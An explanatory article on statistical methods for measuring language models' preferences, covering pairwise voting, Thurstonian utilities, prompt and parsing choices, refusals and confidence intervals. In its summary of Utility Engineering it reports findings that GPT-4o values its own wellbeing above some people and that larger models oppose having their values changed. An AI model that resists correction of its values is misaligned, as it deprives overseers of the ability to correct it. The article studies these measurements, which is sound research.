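# Reporting uncertainty in the measured preferences of language models

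## How a model's choices become a ranking

Preference elicitation measures what a language model favours. Researchers write short descriptions of states of the world, called outcomes, and ask the model to choose between two of them at a time, thousands of times. They then fit a statistical model to the answers, which gives each outcome a number called its fitted utility. Sorting the outcomes by this number produces a ranking, which papers tend to present as the language model's values. "Preference" here means a regularity in the answers, which may or may not correspond to anything inside the model.

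The best-known result of this kind dates from February 2025. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan. GPT-4o never gave that number in an answer. It only ever replied "A" or "B", and the researchers got from there to ten-to-one in five steps:

1. They wrote outcomes of the form "N lives in country X", for several countries and several values of N.
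2. They showed GPT-4o two outcomes at a time and counted each answer as a vote for one of them.
3. They fitted a utility to every outcome, so that differences between utilities predict the votes.
4. For each country they drew a curve through the fitted utilities, with utility rising in the logarithm of the number of lives.
5. They read off how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. That ratio is the exchange rate.

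The last two steps belong to exchange rates. Nearly every published ranking of a model's values rests on some version of the first three.

### From outcomes to votes

For their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 outcomes ranging from trivial to catastrophic, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on these outcomes, though the appendix lists 28 open-source models.

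The question is a forced choice. The prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world, followed by "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model is told to reply with only "A" or "B", with no option for "neither" or "they are equal". It is not asked to bring about either state, or told that choosing one means losing the other. So "willing to trade" in the ten-to-one claim is already an interpretation of the votes.

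A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a chat model samples its words at random and can answer "A" to a prompt now and "B" to the same prompt a moment later. In the version of the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues describe asking about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They swap the order because a model's choice can depend on an option's position. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option was listed as A. It chose the money in both orders when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

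Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids saying so, and swapping the order of the options turns it into a 10–10 split. They also show that utilities predict a model's other choices much better when they are fitted to the combined answers from both orders. This is weaker evidence than the car example, because averaging would probably improve the fit for any habit about position, whether or not it meant indifference. A reader who sees only the 10–10 total cannot tell whether the model answered at random or said "A" twenty times.

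Then there is the matter of which pairs to ask about. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and twenty votes on each would come to about 2.5 million votes per model. The researchers instead chose pairs adaptively, with a default budget of 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total. The procedure runs like this:

- Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, collect the votes, and fit a first set of utilities.
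- Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose current utilities lie close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
- Ask about a random batch of these, refit, and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, loosen the thresholds, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.

This concentrates the votes on pairs whose order is in doubt, rather than on pairs with an obvious answer, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact. It also means that the pairs are not a random sample, and that the model never compares most pairs of outcomes directly, so their order depends on how each outcome did against others. In an optional last stage, the researchers fill in "pseudolabels" for unasked pairs wherever the fitted utilities already predict a confident answer, and then refit. Pseudolabels are not votes, so counting them as votes when calculating the uncertainty overstates the amount of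 data.

A shorter list avoids the problem. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) cut the list to 50 outcomes and asked about all 1,225 pairs.

### From votes to utilities

The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to the votes is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw. Each time outcomes x and y meet, x gets a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), y gets an independent draw from its own distribution, and the higher draw wins the vote. The probability that x wins then depends on the gap between the two means, d, divided by the combined spread of the two draws, s:

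$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu(x) - \mu(y), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma(y)^2}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. The procedure fits μ and σ for all outcomes at once, to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the observed vote shares. The fitted utility of an outcome is its μ.

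In an invented example, μ(x) = 0.92, μ(y) = 0.31, σ(x) = 0.6 and σ(y) = 0.8. The difference in means is 0.61 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model predicts that x wins with probability Φ(0.61), about 73%, or between 14 and 15 votes out of 20. Halving both standard deviations should make the votes more lopsided, even though the means stay the same. The denominator drops to 0.5, and the prediction rises to Φ(1.22), about 89%.

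The formula uses only the differences between utilities. Multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every μ also leaves them unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes whether an outcome has a utility of 0.92 or 5.92, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Trhlik and colleagues include an outcome in which nothing changes and fix its utility at 0. They fit utilities separately for each context, meaning the task in which the choice comes up, such as writing a news article. They decided against centring each context on its own average because that average can differ between contexts, which would mix up real shifts in utility with shifts in the baseline.

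The choice of anchor affects the ratio between two utilities. In the example above, x has about three times the utility of y. Adding 1 to both lowers the ratio to about 1.5 without changing any vote. The ten-to-one figure does not have this particular problem, because it comes from finding where two utilities are equal, and equal utilities stay equal wherever the zero is.

σ describes how much the draws for an outcome vary from one comparison to the next, not the margin of error on μ. As more votes are collected, the estimate of σ settles on some value, say 0.6, while the error in the estimate of μ keeps shrinking. An outcome can therefore have a large σ and a precisely estimated μ, or the reverse. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, uses a version of the Thurstonian model that fixes σ at 1 for every outcome before the model is fitted to any data. Its intervals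 are for an overall measure of how decisive a model's preferences are, and they come from a separate calculation with 1,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated refits on randomly redrawn data).

Researchers usually check the fitted utilities by holding back some pairs and seeing how often the utilities predict the model's choices on them. In the test by Mazeika and colleagues, the utilities for GPT-4o did so 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a baseline that answers at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four shorter lists (religions, animal species, countries and policies) and found an average of 94.4%, with no fit below 88.9%. The models' choices therefore largely fit a single ranking of each list. But accuracy over a whole list does not show whether the outcome in 40th place could just as well be in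 60th.

The model also assumes a single order with noise around it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models for repeated choices on four tasks, including deciding whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If those majorities are real, no assignment of μ can reproduce them, because the formula gives x more than half the votes only when x has the higher μ.

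Their formal test is less decisive against *Utility Engineering* than against simpler models. It checks whether x beats z by at least as much as x beats y, and by at least as much as y beats z. This has to hold if every outcome is equally noisy, but *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own σ, so it can fail without any cycle. Still, a mixture of several orders often predicted held-out choices better than a single order did, though a single order was enough for some models and tasks.

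### What *Utility Engineering* claimed

The ranking method would have drawn less scrutiny if the findings had been dull. Mazeika and colleagues made these main claims:

- Preferences become more coherent as models grow. Fitted utilities predict the choices of larger models better, and cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) fall below 1% of sampled triples in the largest.
- The utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers suspect overlapping training data.
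- Models put unequal values on human lives. Besides the ten-to-one figure for the United States and Japan, the paper has GPT-4o trading about ten Christian lives for that of one atheist.
- GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people.
- Larger models are more opposed to having their values changed. The measure is how a model ranks futures in which one of its present preferences has flipped. The researchers add that this does not show current models actively resisting such changes.

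The third and fourth claims require the most processing to get from individual votes to the headline result. All five depend on numbers that would have been somewhat different if the same study had been run again, by an amount that is still unknown.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty is sampling noise. If a model's true rate of choosing x over y is 73%, then 20 independent votes will estimate it with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so x could easily get as few as 12 votes or as many as 17. This noise carries through to μ and then to the ranks. It is the easiest kind of uncertainty to reduce, since collecting four times as many votes halves it.

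More votes on one prompt make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they don't show whether the result holds for other prompts and contexts. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or put long software-engineering logs before the question. Trhlik and colleagues instead changed the task around the question. When Llama-3.3-70B compared countries, changes of context made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrases that kept the meaning and context, and 8 of 150 for changes of sampling temperature. A study that tests only rewordings can therefore find great stability and still miss the effects of context.

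Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes the general problem. When papers in this field report confidence intervals, the intervals usually cover only repeated sampling at identical settings. Adding data doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the settings, so the intervals narrow around a value specific to one arbitrary configuration. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Those studies used models as raters and did not measure the models' own preferences, so the percentages may not carry over. Wording is also not always the main source of variance. In the safety data, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of rating model accounted for 43.8%.

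The remaining source of uncertainty is how researchers process the data. They decide how to turn a reply into a vote, what to do with refusals, whether σ may differ between outcomes, whether to add pseudolabels, and which results to leave out. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, dropped a country or person from the exchange rates when the logarithmic curve fitted its utilities badly. Each decision may be reasonable, but standard errors don't reflect these decisions because they aren't random. The only way to find out how much they matter is to redo the analysis with other reasonable decisions and report both results.

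### Who has asked for fuller reporting

Several groups have asked for some part of this, mostly without referring to one another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) want researchers to pre-register such evaluations, by publishing the design before seeing results, and to have others try to break them. In their own attempt to break one, they gave GPT-4o a "no preference" option when it compared lives in different countries, and it chose that option every time.

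Trhlik and colleagues ask that any claim about a model's values be reported with the contexts that produced it. Messing asks for a breakdown of the variance by source, from a small pilot study if necessary, and for intervals that include all of that variance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) deals with leaderboards of models, but its argument also applies to outcomes. It argues that if people act on the ranks, the ranks themselves should have intervals, and it derives these from confidence sets that hold for all the utility differences together.

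The most concrete request is a checklist by Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, for studies that use language models to grade learners' writing. In Kishore's worked example, repeated runs of a single prompt on a single model agree at .93, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of one such score drops to .74 once other acceptable prompts and models count as part of the measurement. The data are simulated, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about any real model. Part of the drop also comes from swapping models, which would make no sense in a study of one model's preferences. The checklist is still easy to apply to such a study. It calls for every prompt wording and how the researcher established that the wordings are equivalent, the model version and date of access, the sampling settings, the variance components with their intervals,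 the parsing rules, and the number of unusable replies and how they were handled.

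## Prompts, answer formats and parsing rules

Each vote is extracted from the text a model writes in reply to a prompt. Researchers choose the wording of the question, the labels and order of the options, the system message (standing instructions that come before the question), the sampling temperature and the maximum length of the reply. They also choose how a program finds the answer in the text and how to treat replies that contain none. Any of these choices can change the vote, and readers can't tell from the fitted utilities which choices were made.

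### The wording behind a figure

The code that Mazeika and colleagues released contains two versions of the question about people with a terminal illness, "terminal_illness" and "terminal_illness2". Only the second includes the phrase "who would otherwise die". This difference became important when a critic argued in an online forum that a model could read the two options as pieces of news that might both be true. One of the researchers first explained that they had intended this, and later defended the experiment with a prompt that, in the researcher's view, clearly implied that only one of the two could happen.

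The critic replied that the released notebook loads the results for "terminal_illness", without the phrase, and draws a plot identical to the published figure of exchange rates between countries. The researcher's next reply did not say which version they had used. The notebook makes the version without the phrase more likely, but readers should not have to work this out from file names. The choice of version may well matter, because the gaps between countries shrank a lot when the critic reworded the question to make the options mutually exclusive.

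The system message can matter as much as the question. When Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, their system message included the instruction "Never say they are equal or refuse to choose" and told the model to put the chosen country alone on the last line. In a second run on Llama-3.3-70B, they required an immediate answer without reasoning, and fewer than 0.5% of the replies failed to parse. This low failure rate shows that the parser worked well, but it is little evidence of how often the model had a preference, because the prompt ruled out any answer except a choice.

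Researchers also decide whether to ask each question in a new conversation. *AMEL* (2026) tested how earlier answers in a conversation affect yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a piece of code is ready for production. Filling the earlier turns with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested, and five such turns had about as much effect as fifty. *AMEL* did not test choices between outcomes, but a study that put hundreds of pairs of outcomes into one long conversation would run the same risk.

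### What to do when the order matters

Swapping the order of the options gives two answers for each pair, and sometimes they contradict each other. In the country comparisons of Trhlik and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B chose the same country in both orders 81.6% of the time when it could reason first, and 87.7% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Mazeika and colleagues keep contradictory answers, which cancel out, while Trhlik and colleagues remove them before their main significance test on countries.

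Removing them makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose a model picks x with probability p each time, independently of the order. It picks x twice with probability p² and y twice with probability (1 − p)², so among the pairs that survive, the share for x is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The filter turns a true share of 60% into 69%, and 73% into 88%. It also discards answers about close pairs more often than answers about lopsided ones. It removes half of the answers at p = 0.5 and fewer than a tenth at p = 0.95, so the remaining data come disproportionately from the easy comparisons.

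A habit of choosing the first option can make the distortion worse. Suppose a model compares x and y in 100 pairs of prompts, with the order of the options swapped within each pair. It answers "A" both times in 80 pairs, picks x both times in 15, and picks y both times in 5. Keeping every vote gives x 110 out of 200, or 55%. Dropping the 80 contradictory pairs gives x 15 out of 20, or 75%. Both numbers are defensible, and the second describes the cases in which the model chose by content rather than position, but a reader who sees "75%" without the number of discarded pairs will be misled.

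The size of this effect depends on the model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, ten times under each condition. The order of the options barely affected the choices of models trained for mathematical reasoning, but it strongly affected those of ordinary conversational models. Asking a conversational model to write a paragraph of reasoning first is a different intervention from training it to reason, and may not help. In the Llama figures above, reasoning lowered the model's consistency.

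### Letters, probabilities and temperature

Temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours the likelier words. For a model that answers immediately with one of two letters, the effect is easy to calculate. If it picks x with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.5 this is the same formula as for dropping contradictory answers, so 73% again becomes 88%. At zero it becomes 100%, and asking twenty times produces roughly one answer repeated twenty times. The winner of the pair stays the same throughout, but the gap between the fitted utilities does not. (When the model reasons first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning and the formula no longer applies.)

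Low temperatures also hide minority answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, point out that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. One way around this is to read the probabilities directly from the model, where the developer makes them available. Shen and colleagues compared three ways of scoring an answer on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey:

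- take the model's probability for each option label, such as "A", as the next token (a word or piece of a word);
- score the complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by how predictable the model finds it;
- let the model write ten replies and count the options it chooses.

The researchers put the questions to open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters in three styles: a plain instruction, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included a solved example about which animal lives in water. Separately, they reversed the option labels and replaced the letters with other symbols such as digits. None of these changes should affect a settled opinion, but all three scoring methods gave unstable answers, although larger models were more stable. Scoring the complete answer was the most stable method overall, and counting written replies was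 not consistently better than reading the probability of a letter.

They found that reading the probabilities of the wrong answer tokens can change the top answer on more than half of the questions. A language model treats "A" and "A" with a space in front of it as different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the version with the space. The mistake is easy to miss because the probabilities still look normal.

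Shen and colleagues note that stability is not enough to choose a method, because a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless. They therefore checked whether the measured values predicted how the models rated actions in everyday situations. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The models they tested are small or old by current standards, so these numbers may not carry over to the newest ones. The problem with spaces could affect any study that uses token probabilities.

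### Scales, reasoning and other formats

Röttger and colleagues raised concerns about answer formats in 2024 in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, before the large pairwise studies. Khan and colleagues then measured the size of the effects for cultural values. They gave five models 180 survey questions with known answers from 15 countries. In separate comparisons, they reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", and asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries' own answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A paper could therefore report that a model "thinks like" one country when a different answer format would have matched it to another.

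In a second, less direct experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the five models which version they preferred. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning changed the ratings significantly on three of the six dimensions, as many as changing the model's role between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant did.

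There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a cover letter, so not every difference between roles is an error. Second, the printed prompt for the reasoning condition asks for reasons before the rating, but its template puts the rating first. A model that followed the template would have justified its rating after giving it. We can only spot this because Khan and colleagues published the prompt.

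*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of formats for measuring preferences over outcomes. Hung tested the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes and changed only the way of asking. The outcomes concerned the models' own situation, such as shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. The five formats were a forced choice, a prediction of the model's own forced choice, a direct question about exchange rates, and two "ramps". On a ramp, the model collects points while an attached penalty rises, and the score is the level at which the model stops. One ramp described the levels in numbers and the other in words.

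The forced choice and the prediction of it produced almost the same ordering of outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps had a correlation of 0.86. But the forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung estimates that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's ordering from another's depends on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, this figure averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the estimate.

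That estimate covers only five models, because the data for the other three had too many gaps. Hung also had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp, and acknowledges that a reversed scale there could have produced the negative correlation. Even if the scale and the estimate are both correct, the two formats may measure different things, since a forced choice records which of two states a model picks and a ramp records how many points it gives up to avoid one. The result is still a problem for anyone who reports "the model's preference for continued memory" without saying how they asked. Differences between models over human oversight, however, were largely the same in every format.

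### Finding the answer in the text

Parsing errors can ruin a study. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a parser fault left only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 calls with a stored rating. The researchers had already based preregistered hypotheses on the resulting figures when they corrected the data. They could make the correction only because they had saved every raw reply.

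The wording of the prompt affects how many replies can be parsed. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) had a Llama model answer survey questions on behalf of people described in the prompt. When the prompt used the first person, 99.99% of the replies parsed, compared with 77.28% when it used the third person. The failures included code blocks, lists of the whole scale, and a meaningless number followed by a valid answer. In the last case, a parser that takes the first number will record a different answer from one that takes the last.

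Refusals need their own detection rule, suited to the answer format. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it has fewer than 50 characters. The original search missed refusals with a curly apostrophe in "can't". The length rule would discard every one-letter vote as a refusal, so the study applies it only to written explanations. A phrase search can also flag replies that aren't refusals, such as "I can't deny that B is better".

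Some refusals contain an answer that looks usable. GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate a norm for a particular society and then offered a general estimate. The study of everyday norms excludes these estimates because they answer a different question. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies when a model declines to compare two groups of people but states which option saves more lives overall.

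### Refusals and ties

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between x and y 100 times. It picks x 47 times, picks y 38 times, and refuses 15 times. After each refusal, the researcher sends a second prompt that insists on a choice, and the model then picks x 2 times and y 13 times. The last column of the table gives the utility gap that each share implies in the Thurstonian model if the combined spread is 1.

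| What to do with the 15 refusals | Votes for x | Votes for y | Share for x | Utility gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop them | 47 | 38 | 55.3% | 0.13 |
| Count half a vote for each side | 54.5 | 45.5 | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Use the answers to the second prompt | 49 | 51 | 49.0% | −0.03 |
| Give them all to the more common answer | 62 | 38 | 62.0% | 0.31 |

Studies differ in how they treat unusable answers. Ge and colleagues drop invalid answers. Shen and colleagues divide each unusable reply equally among the options, so with two options each gets half a vote. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, drops refusals in its main analysis. As part of a check across 48 combinations of analytical choices, it also repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the item's most common answer.

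Dropping refusals assumes that the model would have split the refused questions in the same proportion as the ones it answered. Counting a refusal as half a vote for each option treats it as indifference and pulls the share towards 50%. The second prompt replaces these assumptions with data, but it puts more pressure on the model. In the example, the second prompt reverses the order of x and y.

If all 15 refusals had gone to y, the share for x would be 47%, and if all had gone to x, 62%. These bounds hold whatever the reason for the refusals. The distance between them equals the refusal rate, so collecting 10,000 answers instead of 100 would not narrow it if the model kept refusing at the same rate. The larger sample would, however, reduce the standard error on the 55.3% from about 5 percentage points to about half a point. A confidence interval based on that standard error would look very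 precise and would exclude the 49% from the second prompt.

Refusals fall unevenly across models and questions, which makes them matter more. In Hung's data, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63.3% of cases and refused in 18.4%. Hermes, a Llama-based model, gave usable answers in 37.1% of cases, partly because a third of its replies ran into the token limit. Usability also varied with the format, from 92.3% of answers on the verbal ramp to 71.9% for the direct question about exchange rates. Claude and Hermes were among the three models missing from the main analysis, so its headline estimate describes the models that answered most readily.

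Missing ratings can also bias a comparison within one model if they are more common in one condition than another. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how far a model's ratings shift with the ideology of a persona in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating, and raising the token limit tenfold made no difference. Ratings were missing for 47% of conservative personas and 37% of liberal ones. The estimated effect of ideology was 1.06 using all available ratings and 0.90 in a matched comparison. The researchers decided that matching could not fix the problem and left the model out of that part of the study.

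A tie differs from a refusal because the model has answered the question. GPT-4o always chose "No preference" between lives in different countries when Khan and colleagues allowed it. When they asked the same questions on a scale without that midpoint, its answers showed a hierarchy of countries.

Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced choice creates the hierarchy. But GPT-4o may instead have weak leanings that appear only when no neutral answer is available. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also always compared one life with one life, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would stay neutral between ten lives and eight. Under either explanation, "GPT-4o ranks country X above country Y" omits that the model rates them as equal when that answer is available.

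### What to report

Kishore's checklist already covers the prompt wordings, the model version, the sampling settings, the parsing rules and the number of unusable replies. For each published ranking or figure, a report on a model's preferences should add:

- the system message, and the file and code version that produced the result;
- the token limit, and whether the model reasoned first or saw earlier questions in the same conversation;
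- the option labels, and how many swapped pairs gave the same outcome twice, the first position twice, or the second position twice;
- whether votes come from written text or token probabilities, and which tokens count;
- the parser's error rate on a sample checked by hand, and the raw replies;
- separate counts of refusals, ties, malformed replies, cut-off replies and failed calls, by model and by type of outcome;
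- the main result under at least two rules for missing answers, together with the bounds from giving all of them to one side and then to the other.

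## Confidence intervals for fitted utilities

A 95% confidence interval for a fitted utility comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The "true value" can mean either the utility that unlimited votes on the same prompts would give or the utility that unlimited votes across all reasonable wordings would give. An interval for the second is usually wider.

### The bootstrap

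The bootstrap imitates further runs of a study by drawing new datasets from the one that the researchers already have. It needs no new calls to the model. For fitted utilities it works like this:

1. Choose the unit to resample, for example the prompt wording.
2. Draw units at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Each unit brings all its votes with it, and a unit that comes up twice counts twice.
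3. Refit the utilities of all outcomes to the new dataset.
4. Fix the anchor and the scale by the same rule as in the original fit, for example by setting "no change" to 0.
5. Record every utility, and every difference between utilities that the paper will discuss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times.
7. For each recorded quantity, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the two ends of the 95% interval.

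*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which ranks models on creative ideas, uses nearly the same procedure with tasks as the unit. It reports the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give 90% intervals, and these are narrower than 95% intervals from the same data would be.

Step 3 has to redo everything that the researchers estimated from the data. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resamples whole runs of a model 2,000 times, but for some comparisons it reuses the original estimate of a function from an earlier stage. The paper acknowledges that those intervals omit the uncertainty in that stage. Reusing the original pseudolabels in every resample of a preference study causes the same problem, because the resamples then vary less than new studies would.

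The resampling in step 2 has to hold fixed whatever the study design held fixed. Suppose a model always answers "A", so that ten votes in each order of the options give a 10–10 split. Repeating the study would give the same split. But drawing 20 votes with replacement from the combined set gives splits like 13–7 and a standard error of 11 percentage points, because the balance between the two orders is now random. Drawing ten votes with replacement from each order separately avoids this. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, do the equivalent for a leaderboard of models that play games against each other, by resampling separately for each assignment of the two models to first and second position.

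### What to resample

The choice of unit determines what the interval is about.

| Unit | What differs between resamples | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, within each pair, order and prompt | The model's random choice of words | Asking the same questions again would give similar utilities |
| Pairs | Which outcomes met each other | Another random set of pairs from the same list would give similar utilities |
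| Prompts | The wording | Other wordings of this kind would give similar utilities |
| Contexts | The task around the question | Other tasks of this kind would give similar utilities |

Resampling prompts means keeping all the votes under one wording together, across every pair, because a wording that favours an outcome in one pair may well favour it in others. The method also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of acceptable wordings, so using ten light edits of one sentence will make the interval too narrow.

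Resampling pairs makes the most sense when the researchers picked the pairs at random. If they asked about every pair, there are no other pairs to generalise to. The interval is still a useful check because it widens when an outcome's estimated utility depends on which other outcomes it is compared with.

Resampling contexts rarely works in practice. Trhlik and colleagues used five contexts, and drawing five with replacement can produce only 126 different datasets. They also chose the contexts to be distinct from each other, so the contexts are not a random sample of any population. With so few contexts, it is better to report the utilities for each one separately.

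How much the choice of resampling unit affects the intervals depends on how often each unit recurs. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a language model judged research proposals that four other models had written for 200 sets of papers, with six comparisons per set. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27%, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that resampling by prompt instead of by vote made practically no difference for Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, because visitors rarely send the same prompt. Preference studies are at the opposite extreme, since they may use the same few wordings for thousands of questions.

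### Repeats of the same prompt

Suppose an outcome wins 130 of 200 votes against "no change", a share of 0.65. If the votes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.034.

Now suppose that the votes are 20 repeats of each of 10 prompts, and that the true share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. The outcome might win 80% of the time under one wording and 50% under another. Two votes under the same wording will then agree more often than two votes under different wordings. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the fraction of the total variance that lies between prompts:

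$$\rho = \frac{0.15^2}{0.65 \times 0.35} = \frac{0.0225}{0.2275} \approx 0.099$$

The variance of an average of n votes is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². Call the variance of one vote V (0.2275 here) and the number of repeats per prompt m. There are n variances of size V. Each vote also shares its prompt with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of size ρV. Votes under different prompts add nothing. So

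$$\text{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{nV + n(m-1)\rho V}{n^2} = \frac{V}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

V/n is the variance for independent votes. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.099 = 2.88. This raises the standard error to 0.034 × √2.88 = 0.057, so the 200 votes give about the same precision as 69 independent votes.

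The same correction applies to utilities. If the combined spread is 1, a share of 0.65 implies a utility gap of 0.39. Treating the votes as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, and allowing for dependence between votes from the same prompt widens it to roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

If the claim is only about these ten wordings, the variation between them does not count as error, and the standard error is 0.032. The original figure of 0.034 is therefore not quite right for either claim. It would be right for 200 different prompts with one vote each.

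Real design effects can be larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers per prompt and found ρ = 0.258. That gives a design effect of 5.90, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of responses per prompt or item cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many repeats a study collects.

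Researchers have to estimate ρ or use a method that doesn't need it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which are computed directly from the data and allow groups of unequal size. To compute them, researchers take each ordered pair of different votes that share a prompt and multiply the two votes' deviations from the overall average. They then add up the products, divide by n², and add the result to the ordinary variance.

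With only ten prompts, any such estimate is rough. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by 2.26 (from a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96, which widens the interval in the example from 0.54–0.76 to 0.52–0.78. Bootstrapping the ten prompts doesn't make this correction by itself, and its intervals are nearly a fifth too narrow.

### More prompts or more repeats

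The same variance can be split into two parts. With k prompts, m repeats of each, and a standard deviation of τ between prompts, it is

$$\text{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{V - \tau^2}{km}$$

More repeats shrink only the right-hand term, whereas more prompts shrink both. Here is what this means for the example:

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Total votes | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
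| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 0.053 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.047 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.034 |

Spreading the original 200 votes over 20 prompts does slightly better than asking the ten prompts forever.

Hung found the same pattern for formats, such as forced choices and ramps. With five formats and five repeats, the reliability coefficient, which is the proportion of the variance in a model's scores that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce, was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Paraphrases differ much less than these formats do, so a study that generalises only over wordings should need fewer wordings than that. *GYROval* cites a similar calculation, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised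 reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Messing tested how to split a fixed budget on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. The split based on a pilot study put the budget first toward more questions, then toward more wordings. With the same budget, asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

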